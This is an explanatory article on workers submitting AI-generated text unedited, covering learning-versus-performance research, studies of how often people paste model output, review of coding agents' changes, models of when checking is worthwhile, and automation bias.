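# Submitting AI output unedited: what workers learn from it, and what it does to expertise

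## Doing a task with AI and learning from it: the distinctions needed

Unedited submission, or passive pasting, means handing in text written by a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) as one's own work, with no changes or only superficial ones. It is a form of delegation in which the model does the task, or the main thinking in it, instead of the person. Psychologists, education researchers and economists have begun to study what people who work this way can still do on their own, and whether they can tell when the model is wrong. Their findings conflict, partly because the researchers measure different things and call them all "skill" or "learning".

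Suppose a manager at a lender asks two junior analysts, Nadia and Paul, each to write a two-page memo on whether a furniture chain can afford more debt. Both give the same model the same figures and get back the same memo. Nadia pastes it into an email and sends it. Paul asks the model why it chose a particular ratio of earnings to interest, recalculates the ratio himself, and works out how it would change if sales fell by a tenth. He finds no problems, so he also sends the memo unedited.

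The manager now has two identical documents. By the definition above, both analysts made an unedited submission, and comparing the texts can't show which of them learned anything. Paul may have learned nothing because he knew all of it already, and Nadia may have learned from reading the memo closely on the train home. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a strategy draft, which can be novel and useful whether its author reworked the AI's proposals or took the first response. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) makes it about clinicians, two of whom can reach the same decision with an AI's help after doing very different amounts of thinking.

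### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before language models existed. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during or right after practice. They define learning as the relatively permanent changes that support retention (still being able to do a task after a break) and transfer (being able to do it in a new setting).

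Learning and improved performance can each happen without the other. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day with no reward, and the rats seemed to be making no progress. On day eleven, the experimenters put food at the end. The rats' errors dropped almost at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have been learning the maze without showing it.

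The reverse case, in which the method that looks better during training teaches less, matters more for AI. In a 1968 study by Baker, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests shortly afterwards. Six weeks later, it did worse than the group that had practised without guidance, and no better than people who had only watched.

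Assisted performance is the quality and speed of a person's work while the AI is available, like performance with the guided joystick. Unassisted capability is what the person can do without the tool, ideally tested after a delay and on new problems. Learning is a lasting gain in that capability. The furniture memo shows only assisted performance. To find out whether either analyst learned, the manager would have to test them some weeks later, without the model, on a different company's accounts.

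### Why effort can help, and when it doesn't

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, explain the gap with two properties of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily something currently comes to mind, and storage strength is how firmly it connects to the rest of what a person knows. On their account, current performance depends only on retrieval strength, while storage strength slows forgetting and speeds up relearning. The conditions that raise retrieval strength fastest are different from those that build the most storage strength, and when something is already fully accessible, further practice adds little storage strength. Bjork and Bjork weren't writing about AI, but the same may apply to an AI answer on a screen, since it is about as accessible as an answer can be.

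Robert Bjork calls conditions that slow people down during practice but help them later "desirable difficulties." Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, and testing oneself instead of rereading. The effects can be large. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people who learned the volume formulas for several solids in mixed order solved 63 percent of new problems a week later, compared with 20 percent for people who learned one solid at a time. Roediger and Karpicke had people read a short passage and then either reread it or try to recall it without feedback. The rereading group remembered more after five minutes, but the recall group remembered more after two days and after a week, even though they had initially recalled only about 70 percent of the passage and never saw the rest again.

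The finding most relevant to pasting AI output is the generation effect, in which people remember an answer better when they produce it than when someone shows it to them. In a standard demonstration, participants see "hot–???" and have to supply "cold", or they read "long–short", and later they remember the words they supplied better. Researchers have replicated this hundreds of times. Even a wrong attempt can help. Kornell, Hays and Bjork asked people to guess the word that went with "whale" before showing them the intended answer, "mammal". Almost every guess in this kind of task is wrong, yet people still remembered more than when they had studied both words without guessing.

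Writing a credit memo is very different from learning word pairs, though, and the theory itself has a limit. Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the background to respond to it; otherwise it gets in the way. Cognitive load theory holds that working memory is small and that instruction fails when it overloads it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, a review that starts from this theory, argues that the benefits of testing and generation vary with how many interacting elements the learner must keep in mind at once, which depends in turn on what the learner already knows. A credit memo has many such elements, so an analyst who has never read a balance sheet may well learn less from an hour in front of a blank page than from a good finished memo. The research suggests that people who could have produced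 at least part of the answer give something up by not trying, but it doesn't prove that working without AI always teaches more.

Asking the analysts wouldn't reliably show how much they had learned either. Kornell and Bjork taught people to recognise the styles of twelve painters, showing some painters' works in a row and mixing the other painters' works together. Participants were better at recognising the styles in new paintings when the works they had studied were mixed. Asked after the test, most believed that seeing each painter's works in a row had worked better.

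### Handing over the thinking

Pasting a memo is an extreme case of cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental effort of a task. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) measured how offloading affects performance and memory, with 172 students in each experiment. The students used tablets to copy arrangements of twelve pictures from one window to another. Only one window was open at a time, so they could either memorise several pictures per look or keep looking back. The researchers made half the students wait two seconds for the original to reappear. Those students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements more accurately in a surprise test.

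In a later experiment in the same series, the researchers forced some students to offload as much as possible but told them a memory test was coming. Those students almost completely made up for the loss. What people intend to get out of a task seems to matter, as well as how much of it they hand over.

According to *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, search engines take over memory and calculators take over computation, whereas generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) worry about handing over evaluation. They use the term metacognitive offloading for when a person leaves the model to plan the work, monitor it and judge the result. They don't object to offloading in general, and they consider it an efficient use of effort for a low-stakes, one-off job whose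 result is easy to check. Riva and colleagues distinguish offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. Nadia probably loses nothing that she was hired to learn if the model formats the memo's tables, but she could if it decides whether the chain can pay its debts.

### Four quantities

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Aysa Fan, 2026; not the Fan just cited) gives these ideas symbols, which makes it easier to see what each study has measured.

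*Z* is the assigned form of help: the interface or settings under which people get assistance. It runs from a tool that delivers answers, through hints and feedback, to a tool that only evaluates the person's own attempt. *A* is the realised division of the thinking, meaning which parts of the mental work the person actually does. Fan treats it as a profile over planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting, since someone can give up one of these and keep another. *Y* is the immediate output. *K*₀ and *K*₁ are unassisted capability before and after a period of use, and the change is

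Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

Here is how the two analysts look in these terms.

| | Nadia | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| *Z*, the form of help | A chat tool that delivers answers | The same |
| *A*, the division of the thinking | The model did nearly all of it | The model planned and wrote; Paul verified |
| *Y*, the output | The memo | The same memo |
| Δ*K*, the change in unassisted capability | Unknown | Unknown |

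The employer controls only the top row. *Z* influences *A* but does not determine it. Paul's tool gave him answers, yet he checked them, and Nadia could click through a hints-only tool without thinking about the hints. A higher Δ*K* for Paul would not prove that questioning the model caused it, since he chose to work that way and may simply be the keener learner.

Fan also distinguishes between stock and formation. A person is in the stock state when their capability in a domain is largely formed and they use AI to apply it, and in the formation state while that capability is still forming. Each state applies to one domain at one time. Nadia may be in the stock state for writing clear English but in the formation state for judging credit, and an experienced programmer returns to the formation state on the first day with an unfamiliar programming library.

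### What usage logs and trials can measure

Most large-scale evidence about how people use AI comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, sampled a million conversations for the March edition of its Economic Index, which sorts conversations into five types: directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning. It groups these into automation and augmentation, both of which are common. In automation, the person has the AI produce the work. In augmentation, as Anthropic defines it, the person learns something, iterates on a task with the AI or gets feedback from it, though the AI may still write much of the text.

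These labels give some information about *A*, but Fan calls them noisy correlates of it, and the example of the analysts shows why. Paul's questions would probably get his conversation labeled as augmentation. But if he had done his checking in a spreadsheet instead of sending the model more messages, his log would look exactly like Nadia's.

The logs contain no measure of *K*. Anthropic reports that people who have used Claude for longer have more successful conversations, but Claude judges success from the conversation alone, and no one tests the user afterwards. One possible explanation Anthropic offers is that users improve through experience. If so, they are getting better at working with Claude, but they may be getting better or worse at the underlying task. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions, and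 it added a survey. The survey will help show what people believe about their work, but it won't reveal much about Δ*K*, because people judge their own learning badly.

Controlled trials have the opposite strengths. Researchers assign *Z* at random, then take the tool away and test what people can do, which measures Δ*K* directly. But the trials run for a limited time and involve between a few dozen and about a thousand people, mostly students and other novices. The logs cover millions of conversations, mostly from skilled work. Fan matched AI usage to education requirements across 670 US occupations and found that usage rose with the schooling an occupation demands (a rank correlation of about 0.43). As Fan points out, an occupation doesn't reveal whether a particular user is still learning, so the correlation shows only that the logs tend toward skilled work.

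Fan calls the result the stock–formation gap: existing methods are far better at measuring how people use the expertise they already have than how they form new expertise. There are exceptions, such as tutoring platforms with built-in tests, but Fan found no study of general-purpose assistants that links people's conversations to their own later unassisted results at meaningful scale. Fan therefore argues that nobody can currently tell whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

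### Forming a skill, keeping one, and checking

The question "Does AI make people worse at their jobs?" combines three questions that need different evidence. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) separate them in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, a theoretical paper that uses radiology and surgery as examples.

One concerns skill formation, the acquisition of a capability that a person does not yet have. AI can harm skill formation even when the person improves. Nadia's Δ*K* over her first year could be clearly positive and still be smaller than it would have been without AI. Testing her before and after is therefore not enough, and researchers need a comparison group that learned without the tool. Greengrass calls a capability's failure to form never-skilling, and calls it mis-skilling when a person absorbs the AI's errors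 into later reasoning. Paul is also at risk of mis-skilling if the model's explanation of the ratio was wrong and he believed it.

Skill decay is the loss, through lack of practice, of a capability that a person once had. It applies more to the analysts' manager than to the analysts. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that experts may not notice it, because they never stop doing the task. A surgeon with an AI assistant, for example, still operates successfully every week but no longer practices some of the thinking involved. The surgeon's results may not reveal this until the assistant is unavailable or wrong.

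Verification means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use, and finding its errors. People can fail at this even when their skills are intact. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss what the aid fails to flag. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish it from skill loss because the bias disappears when the aid is removed. Suppose the model had left store leases out of the furniture chain's debts. Nadia might have missed the error because she trusted the memo and didn't check it, or because she didn't know that leases can count as debt. Her manager would see the same mistake in both cases, but requiring her to check every figure would help only in the first.

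## How often people submit model text without changing it

Wherever researchers have looked, they have found that people commonly submit a model's text unchanged, as Nadia did with the memo. Their estimates depend heavily on the method they used. Some asked people whether they had edited the model's text, while others timed them, compared the final text with the model's, or sorted conversations by type. The estimates range from about a third of the people in one experiment to more than three-quarters of the letters on one website, and none covers office work as a whole.

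### A paid writing experiment

The best-known figures date from early 2023. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 453 college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and learned they could use it for the second.

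Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 in bonuses for quality. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from. Noy and Zhang saved each participant's text every minute, so they could see when a large block of text appeared and how long the person kept working afterwards.

Access to ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 16 and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. In the published version of the study, 33 percent of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output without editing it, and 53 percent reported editing before they submitted. In the snapshots, people who said they had edited stayed active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and most for two minutes or less. They typically replaced a placeholder or moved a sentence.

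In the published version, the share who reported submitting the first output unedited is 33 percent. Many people instead quote 68 percent, the figure from the earlier working paper. The published version also includes a figure of 68 percent, but it is the share of the ChatGPT group who had never used ChatGPT before the experiment.

The difference between 33 and 68 percent matters less if submissions with superficial changes count as unedited. More than half of the 53 percent who edited had stopped within two minutes. Together with the 33 percent who changed nothing, this means at least about 60 percent of the group submitted something very close to what ChatGPT wrote. Noy and Zhang conclude that almost everyone did.

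The editing doesn't seem to have helped. Noy and Zhang found no correlation between how long people stayed active after pasting and the grade they got. That is weak evidence by itself, because people may edit longest when the draft is poor, and because the graders agreed only moderately (two graders' marks for the same text had a correlation of 0.44). But the graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw text, which suggests their editing added little that the graders valued.

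Some participants had more at stake because they could earn an extra $3 for each grade of 6 or 7, but ChatGPT saved them about as much time as it saved everyone else. Noy and Zhang also let 30 percent of the ChatGPT group use ChatGPT to revise the text those participants had written without it for the first task. Of these, 19 percent replaced their own text with ChatGPT's, and another 17 percent used ChatGPT to edit their own text.

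These numbers may not apply directly to an office, because the tasks were short and self-contained and called for clear, fairly generic writing. The graders weren't checking facts, and nobody needed to know anything about a particular client. Two weeks after the experiment, participants who were using ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness there at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their company or customers. A press release for an imaginary product needs less fixing than one for a real product, so people may well have edited more at work than in the experiment. However, models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, which could lead people to edit less.

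### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

People competing for real jobs spent even less time on the model's text. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com, a website where workers around the world apply for short remote jobs. The bids were for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. In April of that year, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for the job in question. The worker could send the letter immediately or change it first. (The paper is mainly about how employers then gave well-tailored letters less weight.)

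Of the workers who had the button, 64.6 percent tried it at least once. Most of them then used it either rarely or almost always. About 47 percent used it for fewer than a tenth of their bids, and about 26 percent used it for more than nine-tenths.

The site recorded when a worker clicked the button to generate a letter and when they submitted the bid. Cui and colleagues treated the time between the two as editing time. Workers submitted more than 75 percent of the generated letters within a minute of clicking. They spent five minutes or longer on about 5 percent, and the average was 1.18 minutes.

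The true share of letters that went out nearly unchanged is probably higher than 75 percent, because the measured time included reading the letter and interruptions such as answering the door. Someone who took forty seconds can't have rewritten much, and even someone who took four minutes may have changed nothing.

The share of *workers* who edited very little differs from the share of letters, because a minority of very active bidders sent most of the bids. Cui and colleagues divided workers by a rough measure of writing skill: how much distinctive vocabulary their letters had shared with the job posts before the tool existed. About 68 percent of the weaker half spent less than a minute editing each letter on average, compared with 51 percent of the stronger half, or roughly 60 percent of workers overall. Workers at the 90th percentile of this skill measure spent about 42 seconds longer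 per letter than those at the 10th, a gap of more than half the overall average editing time.

The people best able to improve the draft spent the most time on it, and the editing may have helped them get hired. Cui and colleagues compared letters from the same worker, so the result can't be explained by better workers both editing more and getting more offers. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time, about 3.2 minutes, was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of a job offer. Generated letters led to an offer 0.44 percent of the time on average, so this is an increase of about two-thirds. The same increase in editing time was associated with a 0.64 percentage point higher chance that the employer would get in touch, compared with an average of about 6.2 percent.

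Cui and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A worker who sees a job that suits them perfectly will probably take more care over the letter, and would have had a better chance of getting the job anyway.

Even so, the result seems at odds with Noy and Zhang's finding that spending more time after pasting wasn't associated with better grades. One possible explanation is that the graders judged general quality, while employers wanted evidence that the applicant had understood their particular job, which a minute or two of editing can supply. Another is that Cui and colleagues had 615,150 generated letters, enough to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point, which would be undetectable in a sample of a few hundred people.

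### Comparing the texts

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) compared what people submitted with what a chatbot had written for them. This comparison shows what each person changed, which editing time does not. The study had only 21 writers, who produced 41 usable opinion pieces about remote work. Tabach warned 12 of them that an AI detector would scan their work and gave the other nine no warning.

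The overlap score runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three measures of similarity between the submission and any single reply from the chatbot. One is the share of the submission's three-word sequences that also occur in the reply. Another counts all the matching text, even if the writer has moved it around. The simplest looks for one long paste:

*ℓ* = *L* / |*S*|

Here *L* is the length of the longest run of characters that appears in both texts, and |*S*| is the length of the submission. If the writer pastes the whole reply and changes nothing, *ℓ* is 1.

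The median score was 0.978 for the writers who got no warning and 0.953 for those who did, so the typical document was nearly a verbatim copy. Six of the 41 scored at or near zero, and in at least three of those cases the writer never messaged the chatbot.

We can't infer from these numbers how often workers paste chatbot text. Tabach recruited friends, classmates and other contacts, many of them with graduate education. A short tutorial encouraged them all to use the chatbot, and nothing depended on the quality of what they wrote. The writers spent about ten minutes on each piece on average and sent the chatbot only two or three messages, yet most submitted something very close to one of its replies. A text comparison can't show whether they spent that time thinking hard about the argument or doing something else.

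The score also doesn't count cutting as editing, because *ℓ* divides by the length of the submission. A writer who deletes the weaker half of the chatbot's essay and submits the rest gets a 1. Someone who writes the whole piece, asks the chatbot to fix the commas and pastes the result back would also score 1.

Counting how often workers paste text can overstate how often they use AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and recorded their keystrokes. Of the 46 summaries, 41 involved pasting. But a classifier the researchers had trained for this task labelled only 15 to 21 of the 46 as written by a model, depending on how strict they made it. Many workers had pasted in passages from the abstract. Counting pastes alone would have put AI use at 89 percent,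 compared with the classifier's 33 to 46 percent.

### What usage logs add

All of these studies cover particular tasks, and the largest uses data from 2023. Usage logs are more recent and cover far more kinds of work. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations into five types. The closest to Nadia's is the directive type, in which the user gives Claude a task and takes the result with little or no further input. "Translate this document" is one of Anthropic's examples. The March 2026 edition covers a week in February, when directive conversations were the most common type at 32.6 percent, according to Fan.

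That number measures something very different from Noy and Zhang's 33 percent. About 42 percent of the conversations on Claude's consumer site that week were personal, and many directive requests are for things nobody would submit, such as a recipe or a football score. Some people also rewrite the result of a directive conversation in a word processor, which the log doesn't record.

Delegation isn't clearly increasing on the consumer site. Augmentation, the more collaborative category, went from 52 percent of conversations there in November 2025 to 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were much less likely than newer users to use it directively, and more likely to iterate. They may have learned to work more closely with the model, or people who like working that way may be more likely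 to keep using it.

Much directive use comes from companies that connect Claude to their own software through a programming interface. Anthropic reports that this traffic is far more likely to be directive. When a program sends Claude a sales lead and gets back a cold email, the customer may be the first person to read it.

The product people use also seems to matter a great deal. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. In the chat app and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which can work on a task for hours by itself, the median session had one human prompt. The requests were similar. Someone who goes through 13 rounds may ask for many edits, such as a shorter introduction or a better example, and still paste the last version unchanged. As Tabach points out, a writer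 who spends ten minutes adjusting a draft's tone and length in the chat gets the same overlap score as one who pastes the first draft.

### Four measures, two analysts

Applying each measure to Nadia and Paul makes the differences easier to see. Suppose Paul's questions and checks took twenty minutes.

| Measure | Nadia | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "I didn't edit it" | "I didn't edit it" |
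| Text overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Time from draft to sending | Under a minute | Twenty minutes |
| Usage log | Directive | Probably validation or learning |

Self-report and text overlap correctly measure whether the text was changed, but not whether it was checked. The timer distinguishes the two analysts only because it wrongly counts Paul as a heavy editor, when he didn't change a word. The log would record his questions, but not whether he sent the memo.

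Self-report is also weak because people decide for themselves what counts as editing. Noy and Zhang could tell that most participants who said they had edited had done very little only because they also had the snapshots. A good study of unedited submission at work would need at least two of these measures for the same people, and a way to find out whether they had read the draft, which none of the four measures records.

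### Code that nobody pastes

Programmers used to accept model code a few lines at a time, as suggestions in their editor, and the results look much like those for writing. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) analysed 53,600 edits that developers made after accepting such suggestions. It reports that they mostly either kept the code with few changes or removed it entirely, and that editing dropped steeply within 15 minutes. Unlike the changes to press releases and emails, however, the changes programmers made were often substantial. Of the recorded edits, 56 percent altered what the code did, and only 10 percent were adjustments that left its function much the same. This may be because a program that does the wrong thing often fails visibly, while a mediocre paragraph doesn't.

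Coding agents write changes directly into a project's files, so the user doesn't paste anything. An agent can then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main version of the software. Without a pasted draft, there is no starting point for measuring editing time. The person approves or rejects the changes, so what matters is how carefully they review them first.

Approval rates are high in the areas researchers have examined. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) looked at 1,997 pull requests for software documentation, 1,478 of them written by AI agents. Developers accepted 86.8 percent of the agents' line edits on average, and in 34.5 percent of cases no human later deleted anything from the files. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build code, the instructions for assembling a program from its parts. Reviewers often approved these changes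 with only "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody read the code. The changes may have been good, and a reviewer who studies a change for half an hour and finds no fault may also write "LGTM".

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of these, 56 percent said they inspect diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, and 63 percent said they compare the output with the requirements, which a developer can often do without reading the code. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. But only 7 percent said they review pull requests with a lot of AI code in roughly the same way as any others, and 57 percent said they pay more attention to whether the changes are needlessly large or complex.

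*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds over AI code than over human code, which is evidence against the idea that developers approve everything without scrutiny. But the data include only conversations, so they leave out changes that someone merged without comment. Reviewers may discuss the AI code they stop to examine at greater length while letting more of the rest pass.

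The same problem is reaching people who don't write code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it builds the agents and has reorganised its work around them. Its employees now spend some of their time building tools to track what the agents are doing.

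## Why workers leave the text as it is

Reading everything a model writes takes time, and sometimes that time costs more than the mistakes would. Pasting can then be the right decision, even for a careful worker. A simple rule is to check the text when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the text contains a serious error, *q* is the chance that the worker would catch it, *L* is the loss if it gets through, and *c* is the cost of checking.

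Suppose 5 percent of Nadia's memos contain an error that would cost the lender $200, she would catch 60 percent of these errors, and each check takes $5 worth of her time. A check then prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6, which is more than the $5 it takes, so she should check. If a better model makes such errors in only 2 percent of memos, a check prevents an average loss of only $2.40, so she should paste the memo without checking it.

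The value of a check depends on Nadia's skill as well as the model's error rate. If she knew less about accounting and would catch only 40 percent of the errors, a check would be worth just $4, even at the higher error rate. By this rule, beginners have less reason to check than experts, although they probably have more to learn from checking.

The rule leaves out the value of that learning. Working through the figures might teach Nadia to judge credit, which would improve her later memos and help her catch more errors in them. At the 2 percent error rate, checking is still worthwhile if the lesson is worth more than $2.60. But she would have to guess that value, and she would be spending $5 now for a benefit that might take years to arrive.

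Who would benefit from the learning also matters. Nadia could take her knowledge of credit to another lender. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, discuss the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument about portable skills like this one. In a competitive labour market, Nadia's employer would have to match what other employers would pay for the skill, so it would get no return on training her. Becker therefore argued that workers receive the return on such training and pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn. If Nadia's salary is fixed, the lender pays for the time she spends checking and she gets most of the benefit from what she learns. She may still not take the opportunity. Singh and colleagues cite work by Poulidis and others showing that learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term harm.

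### When pasting suits the worker but not the employer

The lender would lose the $200, and Nadia might lose nothing. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out mathematically what happens when workers and employers have different stakes. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and *s*, the effort she puts into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. The chance that the final result is right is

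(1 − *d*)*w* + *d a* + *d*(1 − *a*)*φ*(*s*)*w*

where *w* and *a* are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that she detects an AI error. The first term covers tasks she does herself, the second covers tasks the AI gets right, and the third covers AI errors that she finds and fixes.

Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who makes no effort finds no errors, and that checking gets harder the more she does, while turning up fewer additional errors. In their model, the employer has more at stake in the result than the worker does and bears only part of the burden of her effort. The worker knows how accurate the AI is and does what is best for herself, so any harm to the employer comes from sensible choices rather than bias or carelessness.

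Her payoff rises or falls in a straight line with *d*, so she either delegates everything or nothing. That leaves three ways of working: doing the task by hand, delegating and checking, or delegating without checking, which is pasting. A tiny change in her ability or the AI's can tip her from one to another. (If heavy delegation has an increasing cost of its own, the change is more gradual.)

Workers who catch AI errors well become more valuable to their employer, including slow workers who previously fell short of its standards. Workers who delegate to AI but check its output badly can become less valuable, even if they were fast and satisfactory without it. Workers who continue to work by hand are as valuable as before.

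In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75 percent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 percent right. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, which also loses 0.3 units for every unit of effort she puts in. If she can't detect AI errors at all and the task would take her 2 units of effort, pasting the AI's answer saves her 2 units and loses her an average of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, so she pastes. The employer saves 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and loses an average of 0.10 × 26 = 2.6.

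Better AI can make this worse. Suppose a quicker worker loses only 1 unit by doing the task by hand and 1.4 by pasting the AI's answer. She does it by hand, and 75 percent of her work is right. If the AI improves from 65 to 70 percent accuracy, she loses only 0.7 by pasting, so she starts doing that, and the share of her work that is right falls to 70 percent.

Getting better at checking can also hurt the employer. Suppose a task takes a worker 1.1 units of effort, and she does it by hand because she isn't quite good enough at checking to make delegation worthwhile. If her checking improves slightly, she switches to delegating and checking. By the paper's formulas, she then catches about 31 percent of the AI's errors, and about 73 percent of her results are right. She gains slightly because she saves effort, but the employer loses. If her checking kept improving, the employer would eventually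 gain too.

These results are theoretical, and Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the effects visible. They treat each task separately, which leaves out learning, and they ignore the time people waste on suspected errors that turn out to be fine. They also show how the quantities could be estimated from real data, using a clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with the AI, which took about a third less time. This fits the idea that people give up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

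### Trusting the AI too much

Real workers don't know exactly how accurate the AI is, and many trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in aviation, medical diagnosis and other work, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to distinguish this bias from ignorance by counting the cases in which someone makes a correct judgment and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. Nadia's mistake wouldn't be included if she had never known that leases can count as debt.

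In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables from the companies' reports. Participants who had to correct the wrong figures they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, sceptics may simply be more careful people.

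Shaw and Nave found that people can give up their own judgment to AI even on short puzzles. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of a test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its advice was right. Right advice improved accuracy, but wrong advice lowered it below the level people reached without AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

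In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) expected that people who understand how an AI works would supervise it better. They recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

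Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions. The second group understood the system better, but their finished letters contained more errors, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video may have made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it more.

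The evidence for this is fairly weak. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, how much they edited them or how much text they wrote themselves, and their letters got similar ratings for relevance, flow and tone. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory. The result was the opposite in a pilot with eight people, where 11 percent of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned how the system worked contained errors, compared with 22 percent for the others. The group with the longer video also had fewer native English speakers (10 of 24, compared with 16 of 24), which may explain some of the errors in the letters. The trial gives no reason to expect that explaining how a model works will make people check its output more carefully, but it's too small to show that explanations do harm.

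Participants in both groups mentioned the assistant's mistakes in interviews, so they knew it was unreliable. Rismani and colleagues suggest that leaving some mistakes in may have been a reasonable way to finish a low-stakes letter quickly. The participants may have been applying something like the check-or-paste rule. The people in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where longer editing wasn't associated with higher grades, may have done the same.

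### Why experience may not correct the mistake

To apply the rule, a worker needs to know how often the model is wrong, and experience may not teach her this. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that a person supervising a machine may never learn which of them is better.

De Véricourt and Gurkan give the example of a doctor who uses a machine's recommendation to help her decide whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the patient had cancer only if she does the biopsy, and they assume she updates her opinion of the machine only in those cases. They call this verification bias. If she and the machine both miss a cancer, her opinion of the machine doesn't change.

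In another example with invented numbers, the doctor is unsure whether she has a good machine or a bad one. The good one detects 90 percent of cancers and gives false alarms for 10 percent of healthy patients. The bad one detects 80 percent and gives false alarms for 20 percent. A confirmed cancer is only slightly more likely with the good machine, so it raises the odds that she has the good one by an eighth. A false alarm is half as likely, so it halves those odds.

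Now suppose she has the good machine, follows its advice, and sees 1,000 patients, of whom 5 percent have cancer. She will see 45 confirmed cancers and 95 false alarms. She won't learn that the machine was also right about 855 healthy patients, because she never tests them. The machine looks bad, so she goes back to relying on her own judgment. She then does some biopsies that the machine advised against, finds that it was often right, and starts to trust it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this back-and-forth never ends when a machine is better than its supervisor but few cases need action.

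The opposite mistake, trusting a machine that is worse than the doctor, can be permanent. If many patients have cancer, most of the machine's alarms will be correct. Once she trusts it, she stops testing the patients it clears, so she never sees the cancers it misses. She may end up certain that it's better than she is.

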